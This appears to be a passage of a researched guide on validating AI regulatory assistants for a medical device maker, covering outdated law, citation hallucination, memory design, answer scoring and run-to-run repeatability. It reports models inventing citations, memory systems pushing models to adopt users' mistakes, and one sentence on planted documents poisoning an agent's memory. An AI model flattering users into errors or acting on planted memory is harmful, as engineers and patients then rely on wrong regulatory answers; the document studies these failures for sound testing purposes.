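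In one experiment, 13 downloadable models received the sections of law that the court had relied on, in either the version that applied to the case or today's version. Today's version lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the law had changed and by 0.79 points where the section no longer existed. Amendments that changed the relevant rule lowered the score by 0.45 points, while those that changed only the wording did not lower it. In a 2014 case, for example, the court refused a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age payment because the law did not list siblings as heirs. The 2015 version lists them, and a model that read it gave the opposite answer.

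These are modest losses on a ten-point scale, and using the right version of the law raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. But a reviewer who checked only the section numbers would have missed most of the problem, because where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by just 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newer text was the wrong one in this study because Thai courts apply the law in force at the time, whereas a device manufacturer more often has to avoid the older text.

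Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave 33 models a tool for searching current law. The 13 commercial models invented almost no citations, while several small models that rarely or never used the tool invented up to 23.8% of theirs. The commercial models had more trouble citing the right law. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the court's citations, they scored 0.46 to 0.66 when they searched and 0.86 to 0.92 when they received the sections directly. Part of the gap arose because they also cited related sections, which did little harm to their answers.

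That search tool covered only dated statutes, so it was closer to an approved library than to the open web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses that models and agents from 2025 cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Such addresses made up 10.7% of those cited by deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% of those cited by models with ordinary search.

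Health care was one of the worst fields in a second set of questions, with 5.3% to 17.4% of links broken across three models. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1%. Even a working link, however, may lead to a page that is obsolete or doesn't support the claim.

Other studies report much higher rates. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that leading legal AI systems gave false citations in 17–33% of responses. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of academic references that were invalid ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and online search had no consistent effect. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in false legal citations across eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. These studies used different tasks and mostly older models, so a company should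 not apply their figures to a leading model of late 2026. The Thai results suggest that such models rarely invent statutes, so real but outdated sources are the greater concern for a manufacturer.

Automated checking can help, but it misses some errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested whether models could find errors inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the passages that misrepresented a source but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page information was hard to obtain. A company that keeps its own copies of the sources would avoid that difficulty.

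### An approved document set

The usual remedy is to replace the open web with a library the company controls. For each document, the library records the issuing body, country, version, effective date and status ("draft", "in force" or "superseded"). The application should attach this information to every passage it extracts, so that a paragraph from the 2002 guidance reaches the model with its date and status. Old versions can stay in a separate archive for questions about old records.

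Having the software filter documents by date and country is safer than leaving this to the model. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested a date filter with the 13 downloadable models. Compared with a search of today's law, it raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The search still found the court's sections only 48% of the time, up from 40%, so a controlled library does not guarantee that the model receives the right passage.

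A named owner, probably someone in regulatory affairs, approves each addition and withdraws documents that are no longer in force. They also check for updates on a fixed schedule and record the date of each check. The FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents* is a useful starting point because it labels drafts, but a list of new documents may not show which old ones the agency has withdrawn.

The application should also store the passages behind each answer, with their versions and the date. If it reads a web page, it should save a copy of that page. Rao and colleagues found that about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, so a company that had saved only the links would have lost that evidence.

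The main drawback of a closed library is that it can miss a new rule. This can happen within days, as the change to Part 820 shows. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that the FDA released its new inspection programme on 30 January, three days before it applied. The revised software assurance guidance followed on 3 February, and the agency reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 4 February (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA withdrew two older guidance documents, including one from 1997 on design control.

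A library last updated on 29 January would have been wrong on all of these points within a week. The assistant would have kept answering from it, with no sign in the answers that a document was missing. A tool with open web access could at least have found the new inspection programme on the day it appeared.

A company can keep some of that benefit by using web search only to look for changes. The search results go to the library's owner, who opens the original document and decides whether to add it. Engineers keep working from the approved set, and each answer shows when the owner last checked for updates. If the library has nothing on a question, the assistant should report that and refer the engineer to a specialist, because an answer from the model's memory would have no controlled source.

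## Tools that keep memory between sessions

An approved library controls which regulations the assistant reads, but not what the assistant has stored about the company's own devices. The application adds these stored notes to later prompts, so something an engineer typed in March can affect an answer in November.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a list of saved facts, such as "works on infusion pumps for hospitals". Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how the company's chatbot, Claude, saves such facts by topic during a chat, either on request or automatically. Users can read, correct and delete their own entries. The owner of a company account cannot view or edit an employee's entries, although the account's data exports include them. According to Microsoft, its office assistant, Copilot, keeps saved facts in a hidden folder of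 the user's mailbox, where administrators can search for and delete them. Chatbots of this kind usually seem to add the saved facts to the prompt at the start of each conversation (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, *PersistBench*, 2026).

A tool can also search past conversations. Claude retrieves them the way other tools search a document collection, and it links to the chats it used. ChatGPT can draw on old chats too, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that what it takes from them may change over time. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, and users can open or delete the chats listed. OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

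In Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the facts saved from it, so an engineer who deletes an old chat about a device may leave outdated facts in use.

A project groups related chats, such as all those about one pump, and its memory draws on what users said in them. ChatGPT's project-only setting prevents chats inside and outside the project from drawing on each other. By default, Claude's projects also use the employee's general memory, and facts saved in a project can reach chats outside it. Users can separate project memory from general memory on the project's page.

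The fourth design is for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The agent saves notes for later use, such as a list of finished work or a lesson from a mistake. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model sends requests to create, change or delete files, and the customer's application carries them out. The customer therefore decides who can see and edit the files. The model automatically receives an instruction to check its memory directory before doing anything else, and the files it opens become part of the prompt. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a hosted version in which several agents can share one store. Agents can write to the store unless the customer makes it read-only.

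### Why earlier tests may no longer apply

The answer from a tool with memory depends on the question, the model and the stored state:

answer = f(question, model, state)

A company may test the tool with an empty memory, but every later session can change that memory. After a few months, staff are using the tool with memory contents that nobody has tested. This would happen even if the model always returned the same output for the same input, because memory changes the input.

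Testing the tool with some typical sets of saved notes would help, but it could cover only a small share of the possible combinations. Twenty notes, each either present or absent, give more than a million. It is debatable whether a saved note counts as a software change that requires new validation, but a note can change an answer as much as a new setting can, and no company could repeat its tests after every chat.

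Memory also makes it harder to compare answers between employees. Suppose one engineer has told the assistant about the US version of a pump and a colleague has told it about the European version. If both ask whether they must report a new supplier, they may get answers based on different laws. Each answer could be right for the version that person described, but someone who saw only the question and the two answers could not tell why they differed.

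Memory may be on without anyone at the company having chosen it. Microsoft turns it on by default in Copilot. In most Claude organisations created since 31 October 2026, it starts on for each member, while in older organisations each member has to turn it on. A tester and an engineer using the same product may therefore have different settings. OpenAI turns its newer form of memory off by default in workspaces for regulated customers.

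### A remembered risk class

Suppose the pump manufacturer also makes an app that monitors patients' sleep. In March, an engineer tells the assistant that the app is in class IIa, one of the EU's middle risk classes. The assistant saves the note "The sleep app is class IIa" but leaves out the reason for the classification, which is the app's intended purpose.

In September, the company extends that purpose to include monitoring the breathing of patients on opioids and alerting nurses if it becomes dangerously slow. The regulatory team moves the app to class IIb, which brings stricter requirements, and updates the technical documentation, but nobody updates the assistant.

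In November, the engineer asks how often the company must update the app's periodic safety report. The engineer does not mention the app's class, although the answer depends on it. The application adds the March note to the prompt, and the model applies the rule for class IIa. The assistant then gives the wrong interval but correctly cites the regulation in force.

A reviewer who opens the regulation will find that interval there, listed for class IIa. An approved library would not prevent the mistake, because the regulation is current and only the fact about the device is outdated. The approved classification record would reveal the error, but the reviewer has to notice that the answer depends on the device's class and then look up the right one. The visible chat might not show the note or its date. To find the cause, the company also needs a copy of the full prompt, which would contain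 the note, and the note's history, which would date it to March.

Telling the assistant about the breathing alerts might not have helped the engineer. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly.

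The sleep app case resembles the study's harder scenarios, in which a change to one fact affects another. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on the change in 55% of these cases when the question was neutral, but in only 14% when the question assumed the old fact was still true. An engineer who began with "As the app is class IIa" would be asking the second kind of question. The best models are now stronger than those in the study, so these figures are better evidence of how the error arises than of how often it happens today.

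Chao and colleagues also looked at how the memory system LightMem handled new information. It found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Their own prototype checks old entries whenever new information arrives and blocks those that no longer hold. It raised the score of GPT-4o mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

### Experiments on accuracy and agreement

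An old fact can mislead a model even when the correction is in the same prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements per question and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% in one model and 87.8% in the other, and every error was the obsolete answer.

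The "current" facts in this test were invented, and the obsolete ones were often true in the real world, so the models may have been relying partly on what they learned in training. A regulatory tool could have the same problem if its training data included the old Part 820.

Memory can also do harm when no fact has changed, because a model may treat a user's opinion as evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions, both without memory and with each of seven memory systems. The stored history was related to each question but was not evidence for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%.

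Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" lowered its average performance across the benchmark by 9.9% to 27.7%, depending on how the model received the history. An engineer who double-checks an answer this way could get a worse answer than the original.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how often memory made models adopt a user's mistake. They simulated conversations in which a user stated a misconception, then asked a related question that the model had answered correctly without any history. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on 1.1% of science and medical questions when the whole conversation was in its prompt, and on 2.6% to 3.7% with three commercial memory systems. On moral questions, the rate was 5.7% with the whole conversation and 18.1% to 41.2% with the memory systems.

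Much of the increase came from condensing conversations into short notes, which tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. The user's reaction made a large difference. On moral questions, one system's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. Regulatory questions can usually be answered from a text, so they are probably closer to the science questions, where the effect was small.

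Evidence from real users is more mixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 students, averaging 90 queries each, and had models give personal advice with and without this history. Memory profiles drawn from the chats increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. In a second test, models explained political topics with and without a student's history. About half the time, the students rated the two versions differently on how well they reflected their own views.

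*PersistBench* reports much higher failure rates across 18 models. The median failure rate was 53% in tests of whether an irrelevant memory affected the answer, and 97% in tests of whether the model deferred to the user's stored beliefs. However, Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find test examples that made models fail, so these rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

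A model's errors may also pass to the person who relies on it. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small models play learners who questioned a larger model, the teacher, about facts they did not know. Learners whose teacher used a personal history scored 10.5% lower on average than those whose teacher did not. The simulation involved no people, and none of these experiments tested device regulations.

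False entries can also come from outside. If an agent reads a document that someone has written to mislead it and saves part of the text, later sessions may treat that text as trusted memory, according to the technology site i-SCOOP. Removing the document would not remove the saved text from memory.

### What memory adds

With memory turned off, the engineer has to describe the device again in every session and may leave out something important, such as the country of sale. The assistant also loses any corrections. If a specialist tells it that section 820.30 is now empty, it may cite that section again the next day.

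Bensal and colleagues found that accurate memories could correct a model as well as mislead it. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation, the memory systems turned 38% to 43% of GPT-5.2's wrong science answers into correct ones.

 

According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the online retailer Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which verifies documents, reported a 30% gain in speed. The page is promotional and does not explain how the customers measured these results, but this kind of benefit is plausible in repetitive work.

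A manufacturer can keep much of this benefit without letting the tool write its own memory. The class, intended purpose and markets of each device are already in controlled records, and a correction about Part 820 belongs in the approved library. If the application reads the records and the library each time, it needs no saved notes about them. In November, checking the records would have shown that the sleep app was in class IIb.

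### Controls

The sleep app is a useful test of the main controls, because some of them would not have prevented the error.

| Control | Effect on the sleep app error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Keeps the March note out of the prompt | Staff have to supply the context each time |
| Memory limited to one project | None, because the note and the question belong to the same project | Outdated facts stay in use within the project |
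| Versioned and reviewed memory | Prevents it if the reviewer updates the class in September | Someone has to maintain the entries |
| Reset before regulated use | Removes the March note | Staff may forget, and the reset can destroy evidence |
| Logged copy of the state | Reveals the cause afterwards | The wrong answer still reaches the engineer |

Turning memory off is the simplest option, but the company should check what the setting covers. The owner of a Claude account can turn memory off for the whole organisation, but the stored entries remain and are used again if an owner turns it back on. Some projects and related products keep their own memory. An employee can also turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message.

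Memory resets work differently across products. Claude's reset permanently deletes all of a user's memories, including project memories. In ChatGPT, deleting the remembered information leaves old chats in place, and the tool may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A company that may have to explain an earlier answer should export what the tool has stored before a reset.

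Versioned memory is the closest to document control. Anthropic's hosted stores save every change as a new version, but the service may delete old versions after 30 days. Manufacturers keep quality records for years, so they would have to export these versions. A manufacturer can make the store read-only for the agent, which also prevents the agent from saving planted text there, and have a named person approve each change. The store then works much like the approved library, and the manufacturer can test the tool against one version and reassess the tool when the version changes.

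Products differ in which memory events they log. Claude's audit log for large organisations records when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits an entry. Microsoft says that memory actions in Copilot create no audit log entries and that administrators cannot restrict what Copilot saves. In August, Microsoft (2026) said it was developing a feature to keep old versions of Copilot memories and planned to release it in September. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer's application handles every read and write, so it can log the exact text that the model received.

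For the regulatory assistant, the company could turn off automatic memory, supply each device's approved details from a read-only store, and save the full prompt with every answer. The reviewer of the November answer would then see the app's current class, with its approval date, next to the reporting interval.

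## Tools that give free-form interpretations

An approved library and a read-only store of device details give the regulatory assistant the right documents and facts to work from. But it still answers in free-form text, and a company has to decide which answers count as correct before it can test them.

A program can score fixed labels by counting errors. If experts agree that a test report does not meet a requirement, for example, "Satisfied" is the wrong label. Free-form answers are harder to score. If the engineer asks whether the new plastic in the tubing connector requires a new 510(k), one good answer might be two sentences long, while another might work through the FDA's criteria over a page and end with a list of tests to do first. Someone has to judge what each answer means, because the two might share too little wording for a program that compares text to be useful.

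Anyone testing such a tool needs reference answers, and experts don't always agree on them. The Johner Institute found that experts differ on which sentences in regulatory documents state requirements and which only explain or illustrate them. It also found that people classify the same customer feedback differently when they see it again. A company that uses one specialist's answers as the reference is partly measuring how closely the tool's output matches that specialist's personal judgment.

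Omissions make scoring harder still, because nothing in an answer marks the place where a missing condition should have been.

### Checklists and reference answers

One way to deal with these problems is to list the points that any good answer to each question must contain. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) does this for 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Each question has a sample answer, up to five pass/fail criteria and usually a list of the articles to cite. A language model, GPT-5.4, checked each answer against each criterion. In early trials, its decisions were closer to the question writers' when it used the criteria than when it compared an answer with the sample answer as a whole.

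The criteria produce two scores:

loose score = criteria met ÷ all criteria

strict score = questions with every criterion met ÷ all questions

If a test has one question with a single criterion and another with four, and the tool misses one of the four, it meets four of five criteria, for a loose score of 80%. It fully answers only one of the two questions, so its strict score is 50%. The strict score is usually the better guide for regulated work, because an answer that gives three of the four conditions for skipping a submission can still lead to the wrong decision.

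Virgolin and colleagues tested five specialist assistants and three general systems. GPT-5.5 with a document search had a loose score of 95.4% and a strict score of 89.4%. A specialist assistant had the best strict score, 90.3%, but still failed at least one criterion on about one question in ten. The weakest assistant had a strict score of 62.7%. A second round, in which a simulated user warned that the answer might contain hallucinations, changed most scores only slightly and improved one of the weaker systems.

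Many of the failures were omissions. One question was about what a company must do if it has reason to believe that its use of a high-risk AI system may present a risk. In 30 of 48 judgements, the answer failed the criterion on what kind of risk triggers the duty. The advice in one such answer was to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, which is sensible, so a reader without the checklist would have little reason to suspect a gap.

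The question with the most failures asked whether an AI system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's high-risk list but it only structures information or removes duplicates. The criterion required a clear "no", and answers failed it in 45 of 48 judgements, typically by starting with "Not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect the question writer's preference. The hesitation is defensible because Article 6(3) of the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, so a company that used this criterion would be marking down a careful answer.

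Another weakness of checklists is that they mainly give credit for what an answer includes. An answer that met every criterion could still get full marks even if it also contained an invented obligation. A company should therefore have someone record false statements separately.

The model that does the scoring also needs checking. A human reviewer looked at 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions in the AI Act test and agreed with all of them. Agreement was lower in *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of 17,223 questions about drug labels that the researchers developed with FDA reviewers. There, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer that another model had written from a short extract. In a sample of 19 factual answers, the scoring model accepted two-thirds of those that human annotators accepted and none that they rejected. Xiong and colleagues warn that an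 accurate answer could count as wrong because it is fuller than the reference. Scoring this strict makes a tool look worse than it is, but a lenient scoring model could hide errors that matter.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Accuracy, the share of outputs that pass, can be very misleading when the important cases are rare. Suppose the pump manufacturer receives 1,000 complaints, 20 of them critical. A tool that marks every complaint as routine is 98% accurate but misses all 20 critical complaints.

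Another tool catches 19 of the 20 critical complaints but also escalates 100 routine ones. It is right about 19 critical and 880 routine complaints, so its accuracy is only 89.9%. But its sensitivity is 95% (19/20), compared with zero for the tool that escalates nothing. This is why the Johner Institute considers accuracy the wrong measure for a tool that looks for safety problems in customer feedback.

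Sensitivity isn't enough by itself, because a tool that escalated every complaint would score 100% without saving any work. The company should also report how many routine complaints the tool escalates, and decide in advance how many false alarms its staff can handle.

For free text, the closest equivalent to sensitivity is the share of required points that the answer contains. The pump manufacturer could also test the regulatory assistant on past design changes and count how often it recognised those that needed a submission. A missed submission is worse than an unnecessary one, so this figure matters more than its overall accuracy.

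### Accuracy on regulatory tasks

Most published tests on device regulation cover narrower tasks than the engineer's question, and many used models that are now old. *AI for Regulatory Affairs* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2025) tested two small language models on sorting 1,000 devices from China's register into three risk classes. Both were right about 46% of the time. Other kinds of machine-learning models, trained on the register, were right up to 88% of the time on a larger sample.

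The comparison is uneven because the language models received no training on the register. Small models from 2025 are also a poor guide to how well today's best models perform. Still, the study shows that a high average can hide poor results in one class, since the model with 88% accuracy identified only 39% of the devices in the lowest risk class.

A year later, Chattoraj and Joshi (2026), in *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance*, connected another small model to a structured database of FDA rules. The system assigned the right class to 89.1% of 120 device descriptions. Many errors occurred because the description left out important details, such as the intended use or how invasive the device was. The engineer's question about the plastic could get a wrong answer for the same reason.

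The 89.1% figure warrants caution for two reasons. First, one expert supplied all the reference labels, so nobody could measure disagreement between experts. Second, 80 of the descriptions came from the FDA's product classification database, which was also a source for the rules database, so the test may have measured lookup as much as judgement.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to extract information from the FDA's public summaries of AI-enabled devices. The model correctly identified the primary predicate, the earlier device with which the manufacturer compares its own, 98% of the time, but summaries usually state this outright. Accuracy was lower on two questions much closer to what a specialist has to decide about a design change. It was 76% on whether the algorithm or software features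 had changed significantly, and 70% on whether the intended use had changed.

Li and colleagues consider accuracy of around 80% sufficient for many purposes, such as studying trends across devices, but not all. Researchers can correct for errors statistically when they analyse more than a thousand summaries, but a manufacturer can't when deciding whether one pump needs a submission.

Accuracy on hospital data shows a similar decline as questions require more interpretation. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, a 2026 study of clinical registries, a model answered questions that trained staff normally answer from patient records. Its mean accuracy was 96.1% on simple questions about medication and events, and 62.0% on questions about when events happened. Accuracy in extracting predicate numbers is therefore weak evidence that a tool can judge whether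 a design change is significant.

### Asking the same question again

Accuracy tests usually score one answer to each question, so they don't show whether the tool would give that answer again. Suzuki designed the October 2026 test on blood glucose meter documents to measure this repeatability. It covered 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each combination of model and access route counted as one deployment. The Claude models, for example, ran through both Anthropic's own service and Amazon's.

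Suzuki sent all 70 prompts five times on each of two consecutive days and requested settings that should reduce variation where the provider accepted them. The commercial calls cost an estimated $1,291 in total, so a manufacturer could afford a similar test.

The comparison covered the label, the cited files, the cited passages, the exact quotations, the written reason and the complete output. A prompt counted as changed if any two of its five runs differed. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts changed within the first day of testing. Each cell has one figure for each of the two routes, in the order given.

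| Model and routes | Label | Cited passages | Complete output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Gemini API / Agent Platform) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Gemini API / Agent Platform) | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Claude API / Amazon Bedrock) | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude API / Amazon Bedrock) | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Claude API / Amazon Bedrock) | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
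| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI API / Azure OpenAI) | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI API / Azure OpenAI) | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Suzuki's own server) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 14 commercial deployments changed at least one label within the day. The two Gemini 3.8 Flash deployments, one through each route, changed labels only overnight, which brings the total to 12. The other two deployments kept every label through all ten runs, but their wording varied.

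In 12 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the labels did. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's route, gave the same label five times on 59 prompts, but the cited passages varied on 13 of these. A test that recorded only labels would have counted all 59 as stable, although an expert checks the label by reading the passages.

The choice of passage can affect the label. For the prompt about two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 cited precision studies that used ten meters in one run and answered "Satisfied". In another run, it cited a different experiment from the same document, with two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied".

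Suzuki also tested some obvious explanations for the variation. One was temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it through Anthropic's route but still changed four labels. Reducing the models' reasoning increased the variation in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's route, the number of prompts with a changed label rose from 14 to 42. Much shorter prompts, with only six retrieved passages, removed the variation within a day in just three deployments.

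Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the only model that behaved differently through its two routes. The difference in label changes (four and zero) could be chance, since all four would fall on the same side one time in eight if the routes were equally stable. The differences in cited passages (11 and 1) and complete output (31 and 2) are too large to be chance. A validation record that names the model but not the route therefore omits part of what the company tested.

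### A pipeline that repeats itself exactly

Much of the variation may come from how providers run their models. A busy server processes several requests together, and how it groups them can change the order of the calculations. Because computers round numbers as they calculate, a different order can give a slightly different result. That tiny difference may be enough to change the next word, which can change the rest of the answer.

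Suzuki tested this on a server running Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download. Eight senders submitted the 70 prompts at once. With software that makes each calculation independent of the grouping, all 350 outputs were identical. Without it, the complete output varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. The software made the run 18% slower. So, at least for some models, a company can remove the variation that led the drafters of Annex 22 to exclude language models from critical uses.

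The larger experiment covered a complete system, from reading the PDF files to recording the label. It produced 776 assessments of 83 glucose meters from 337 documents. Suzuki then repeated the process after interruptions, in a different order, on another day and on another machine of the same type. All 776 assessments matched the originals byte for byte, as did the result of every intermediate step. The system's answers varied across items, with 380 labelled "Satisfied", 40 "Not satisfied" and 356 "Cannot determine".

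Suzuki works for GFLOPS, which funded the study and sells the system, and is the inventor on a patent application that covers it. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result. Suzuki's affiliation matters most for the choice of test, because the study tested reproducibility, which is the system's selling point. Suzuki states plainly that the study did not measure accuracy.

Exactly repeatable results can still be wrong. On a different model of graphics processor, the system gave a different result for 34 of the 776 labels. A second run on that processor model matched the first exactly. Both configurations were therefore repeatable, but at least one of them must have been wrong on each label where they differed.

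Reproducibility is still valuable to a manufacturer because, if the same input always gives the same output, any difference after an update comes from the update. The company can then list the affected assessments. With most of the commercial deployments, it would need repeated runs to separate an update's effect from ordinary variation.

### What a test with no changes can prove

Four commercial deployments changed no labels within the first day. This does not mean that their true rate of change is zero. Let p be the share of all similar prompts whose label would change within five runs. The chance of seeing no change in 70 independent prompts is (1 − p)^70. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

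(1 − p)^70 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 0.042

The true rate could therefore be as high as 4.2%. At that rate, a manufacturer checking 500 requirements would get about 21 unstable labels. This limit is somewhat too low because the 70 prompts came from 49 combinations of device and requirement. With 49 independent prompts, the limit would be 5.9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company would need 299 independent prompts without a change.

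Running the same prompt more times measures how stable that particular answer is. Five identical results rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 45% that any given run will differ (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). A label that changes one time in five would still give five identical results about a third of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the complaint sorter, where the number of critical complaints in the test matters far more than the total. Suppose the company tests the tool on 300 past complaints, only six of them critical, and it catches all six. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but it could be missing up to 39% of critical complaints. If the company added older critical complaints until it had 60, and the tool caught them all, that upper limit would fall to 4.9%.

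### Labels, quotations and "cannot determine"

A company can make free text easier to check by having the model fill in a form, as Suzuki's system does with its label, short reason and quotations. A program then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation marks. It deletes any quotation it can't find, and if none remain it changes the label to "Cannot determine". In the 776 assessments, this removed 41 quotations and changed 32 labels.

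The commercial models varied in how accurately they copied quotations. Suzuki found in the source about 88% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model ran through Amazon, and more than 99% of those from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Checking that each quotation appears in the source takes almost no effort and catches invented ones. It doesn't show whether a real quotation supports the label, so the reviewer still has to read it in context.

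Quotations also help little when something is missing from the file. An assessment marked "Cannot determine" has no quotation, because no passage can show that the whole file lacks something. This label was given to 46% of the glucose meter assessments and 82% of the infusion pump assessments. For these items, the expert has to search the file much as they would without the tool.

The "cannot determine" option is useful only if the model chooses it at the right times. The model in the clinical registry study declined to answer 1% of the time, although 9% of its outputs were mismatches. In *FDARxBench*, GPT-5.2 correctly declined 98.7% of the questions whose answers were not in the drug label. But it also declined 20.7% of simple answerable questions and 36.6% of answerable questions that required two sections of the label. Claude Opus declined fewer of the answerable questions but answered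 22.6% of the unanswerable ones. Newer models have since replaced those that Xiong and colleagues tested, but a company can measure both kinds of error in any model if its test includes questions whose answers it knows are missing.

The "Cannot determine" option also makes some unstable labels less dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's route, changed its label on 11 prompts, and "Cannot determine" was one of the labels on eight of them. GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's Azure changed its label on ten prompts, but "Cannot determine" was one of the labels on only three. On the other seven, the model switched between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied", so a single run could have given a confident answer in either direction.

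For the question about the plastic, the form could offer the labels "submission needed", "no submission needed" and "cannot determine". It should also have a field for missing facts, such as whether the drug touches the connector. Without that field, the model might have to choose a label when the answer depends on a fact it doesn't have. With these labels, the company could count errors and compare versions of the tool. But the label would still rest on an interpretation, and experts who disagree about a written answer may well disagree about the label too.

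### Whether human experts do any better

People are inconsistent too, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a tool. The evidence partly supports this objection. Knott and colleagues describe a study at a US academic medical centre in which a language model and trained staff extracted quality measures. They agreed 90% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

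kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the model and the staff had a kappa of 0.82, compared with a usual 0.39 between people. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the model and the staff disagreed, expert reviewers found a human error in 40% of cases.

Manufacturers' own reports to the FDA contain mistakes of this kind. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign event types to reports about AI-enabled devices without access to the manufacturer's choice. Human annotators then judged a sample of the disagreements without knowing which choice was the model's. Where the event types differed, the annotators preferred the model's choice 88% of the time. In one report, a patient who could not communicate had stopped breathing during a scan and died. The manufacturer had coded the event as an injury.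 The model classified it as a death, and all four annotators agreed.

In the registry study, by contrast, two trained people agreed on about 98% of the questions before discussing them, while the model exactly matched their final answers 87% of the time. So a company can't assume that its specialists are as inconsistent as those in another study. It has to measure their consistency on the same questions it uses to test the tool.

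A tool with the same error rate as a specialist could still be unacceptable, because the kind of error also matters. The Johner Institute wants companies to judge tools by human performance, so it would not reject a tool for overlooking a complaint, which people also do. But it would not accept invented laws or scientific sources.

Different tools may also make the same mistake. In the AI Act test, one question was about a contractor that adapts a supplier's AI system and uses it to run a gas supply service. The answer had to mention the obligations of both providers and users. Answers from eight systems failed this criterion in 39 of 48 judgements. A company that asked a second chatbot to check the first might see them agree and still miss the omission.

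The pump manufacturer could have two specialists and the assistant independently assess the same 50 past design changes. If the specialists agree on 45, their answers for those changes can be used to score the assistant once someone has checked them against the regulations. The other five have no settled answer to score against, and an engineer with a similar question should probably go straight to a specialist.

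## What the human review must contain

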